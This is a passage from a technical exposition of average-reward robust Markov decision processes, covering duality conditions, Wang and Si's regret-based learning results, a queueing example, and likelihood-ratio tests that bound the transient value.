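If $(u,\alpha)$ also solves the equation with max and min swapped, the remaining entry is also $\alpha$, and strong duality holds in all four pairings. If the equation has a supremum that may not be attained instead of a maximum, stationary policies can still come arbitrarily close to $\alpha$.

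The linked example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows how the remaining entry can be larger. If $p$ can only be 0 or 1, the equation has the solution $\alpha=1/4$, with $u(s_0)=0$, $u(G)=3/4$ and $u(B)=-1/4$, while the swapped equation has $\alpha'=1/2$. An agent that learns $p$ on the first trip guarantees an average of 1/2, because one wasted trip does not affect the average.

Wang and Si show that this holds in general. If every kernel in the set is weakly communicating, a history-dependent agent that may use deterministic actions can get arbitrarily close to the min-max value against a static adversary. If the swapped equation has a solution, the min-max value equals the gain $\alpha'$ in that solution. A kernel is weakly communicating if the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that the process eventually leaves for good under every stationary policy.

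### When the equation has a solution

The constant-gain equation has a solution exactly when the differences between the discounted values $v^*_\gamma(s)$ of different states stay bounded as $\gamma$ goes to 1. In the Big Match these differences are unbounded, because the state where the agent has permanently won is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ more than the state where it has lost.

Wang and Si derive more practical conditions from this. Suppose that, whatever stationary policy the agent uses, the adversary has kernels that steer the process from any state to any other, except for states that the process leaves for good under every kernel. If the agent's permitted mixtures and the adversary's sets are also compact, the equation has a solution. From a good state, the adversary can steer the process to a bad one and then act as it would have from there. Starting in the good state therefore adds at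 most the rewards collected on the way. Compactness gives a single bound on the expected travel time for all policies.

It is often easier to check that the agent can steer the process under every kernel. If it can and the sets are compact, the swapped equation has a solution. That solution also solves the original equation if the sets are convex, or if the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular and the agent may use deterministic actions.

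A queueing example shows why the weaker conditions are useful. One server looks after two queues, each with room for two customers, and at most one customer joins each queue per step. If the server attends only to the first queue, that queue eventually stays empty and the second stays full. If it attends only to the second, the reverse happens. These two policies end in different states, so older results that assume a common recurrent state do not apply. But by switching between the queues, the server can reach every state except the one where both are full, which can never recur. If the set of kernels is closed and convex and all its kernels allow the same moves, the constant-gain equation has a solution and a stationary policy is optimal in all four pairings.

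### Learning when choices are linked across states

A later paper, *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026), drops the product structure entirely but keeps the adversary static. Let $\alpha_P$ be the best average reward an agent could earn if it knew the kernel $P$, and suppose for now that $\alpha_P$ does not depend on the starting state. The regret of a policy after $T$ steps is $T\alpha_P$ minus the policy's expected total reward. Regret is sublinear if regret divided by $T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows.

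Any policy whose regret is sublinear under every kernel in the set is robustly optimal. Such a policy earns the optimal average reward $\alpha_P$ under each kernel $P$, so it guarantees $\inf_P\alpha_P$. This is the min-max value, and by weak duality no policy can guarantee more. The argument uses neither a Bellman equation nor convexity.

Such a policy may not exist. Suppose the agent chooses once between two actions, without knowing which one gives a reward of 1 forever and which gives 0 forever. Whatever it does, its regret grows by at least 1/2 per step under one of the two possible kernels, because it cannot change its choice after seeing the rewards.

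If every kernel is weakly communicating and the agent may use deterministic actions, policies with sublinear regret exist. Some reinforcement learning algorithms have regret that, with high probability, grows roughly like $\sqrt T$ over a known horizon $T$. Wang and Si restart such an algorithm on stretches that double in length, which makes the expected regret sublinear over an unlimited horizon.

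The earlier example with a single shared factor, where the agent bets on whether it will stay in its state or move, shows the advantage of learning over a stationary policy. Suppose the agent now knows that $p$, the probability that the next state is $s_0$, is at least 1/2. We can fit this example to Wang and Si's model, where the state and action determine the reward, by recording each bet's result in the state and giving the reward one step later. This does not change the average reward.

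| Policy | $p=1/2$ | $p=2/3$ | $p=1$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best stationary policy | −0.20 | −0.11 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Optimal policy for $p=2/3$ | −0.25 | −0.11 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Learning policy | 0 | −0.11 | 0 | −0.11 |

The best stationary policy always bets on moving in $s_1$ and bets on staying in $s_0$ with probability 4/5. The policy in the second row always bets on staying in $s_0$ and on moving in $s_1$. The learning agent estimates $p$ from the moves it sees and bets accordingly, which raises the guarantee from $-0.20$ to $-0.11$. The stationary policies here depend only on whether the state is $s_0$ or $s_1$, not on the recorded result.

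### Testing before learning

The average-reward criterion does not penalize slow learning. A policy with a regret of $\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps is optimal by this criterion, even though it is 1,000 behind after a million steps and the gap keeps growing. Wang and Si therefore also consider the transient value. Let $\alpha^*=\inf_P\alpha_P$ be the guaranteed average, and let $R_P(T)$ be a policy's expected total reward over $T$ steps under kernel $P$. The policy's transient value is the infimum over kernels of $\liminf_{T\to\infty}\,(R_P(T)-T\alpha^*)$. It is $-\infty$ for typical learning policies, because they never stop exploring and so keep losing reward under the worst kernel.

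The remedy relies on the agent being able to compute the worst kernel $P^*$ in advance. The agent divides time into stages of length 2, 4, 8 and so on. It begins each stage with a stationary policy that is optimal for $P^*$ and tests whether the observed transitions are consistent with $P^*$. If the test rejects $P^*$, the agent switches to a learning policy for the rest of the stage.

The test divides the likelihood of the observed moves under a mixture of all alternatives by their likelihood under $P^*$, and rejects $P^*$ when this ratio reaches $1/\rho$. If $P^*$ is the true kernel, the ratio starts at 1 and its expected value never rises, so the probability that it reaches $1/\rho$ is at most $\rho$. If the true kernel produces different moves among the states that the policy keeps visiting under $P^*$, the expected time until rejection grows only logarithmically in $1/\rho$. The agent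 can therefore make false rejections very rare without delaying correct ones by much.

In stage $j$ the agent sets $\rho=2^{-\zeta j}$ for some $\zeta>1$. With rewards between 0 and 1, a false alarm costs at most the length of the stage, $2^j$. The expected cost of all false alarms is therefore at most

$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}2^j\,2^{-\zeta j}=\frac{1}{2^{\zeta-1}-1}.$$

Let $D$ now be the range of $u$ for the stationary policy under $P^*$. Wang and Si prove that the transient value is at least

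$$-\frac{2^{\zeta}}{2^{\zeta}-1}\,D-\frac{1}{2^{\zeta-1}-1}.$$

For $\zeta=3$ this is $-\tfrac87D-\tfrac13$. As $\zeta$ grows, the bound approaches $-D$.

The bound requires more than robust optimality does. Besides weak communication and permission to use deterministic actions, it requires exactly one worst kernel. Also, either the stationary policy must keep visiting every state under $P^*$, or every other kernel must change the transition probabilities among the states the policy keeps visiting. The betting example meets these conditions because $p=2/3$ is the only worst case and every other $p$ changes those probabilities.

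The transient value limits the agent's eventual loss but not its temporary loss. If $p=1/2$, the policy for $p=2/3$ earns $-0.25$ per step, which is below the guaranteed $-0.11$. Even a test designed for the true $p$, with a false-alarm probability of 1%, would need about 80 steps on average to detect the difference from 2/3, and the agent would fall about 11 behind the guarantee. If $p=0.65$, the shortfall per step is much smaller, but the test would need about 7,400 steps, and the agent would fall about 85 behind. In both cases the agent eventually makes up the loss, because a learning policy earns more than $-0.11$ per step in the long run. But the temporary loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches 2/3 from below.
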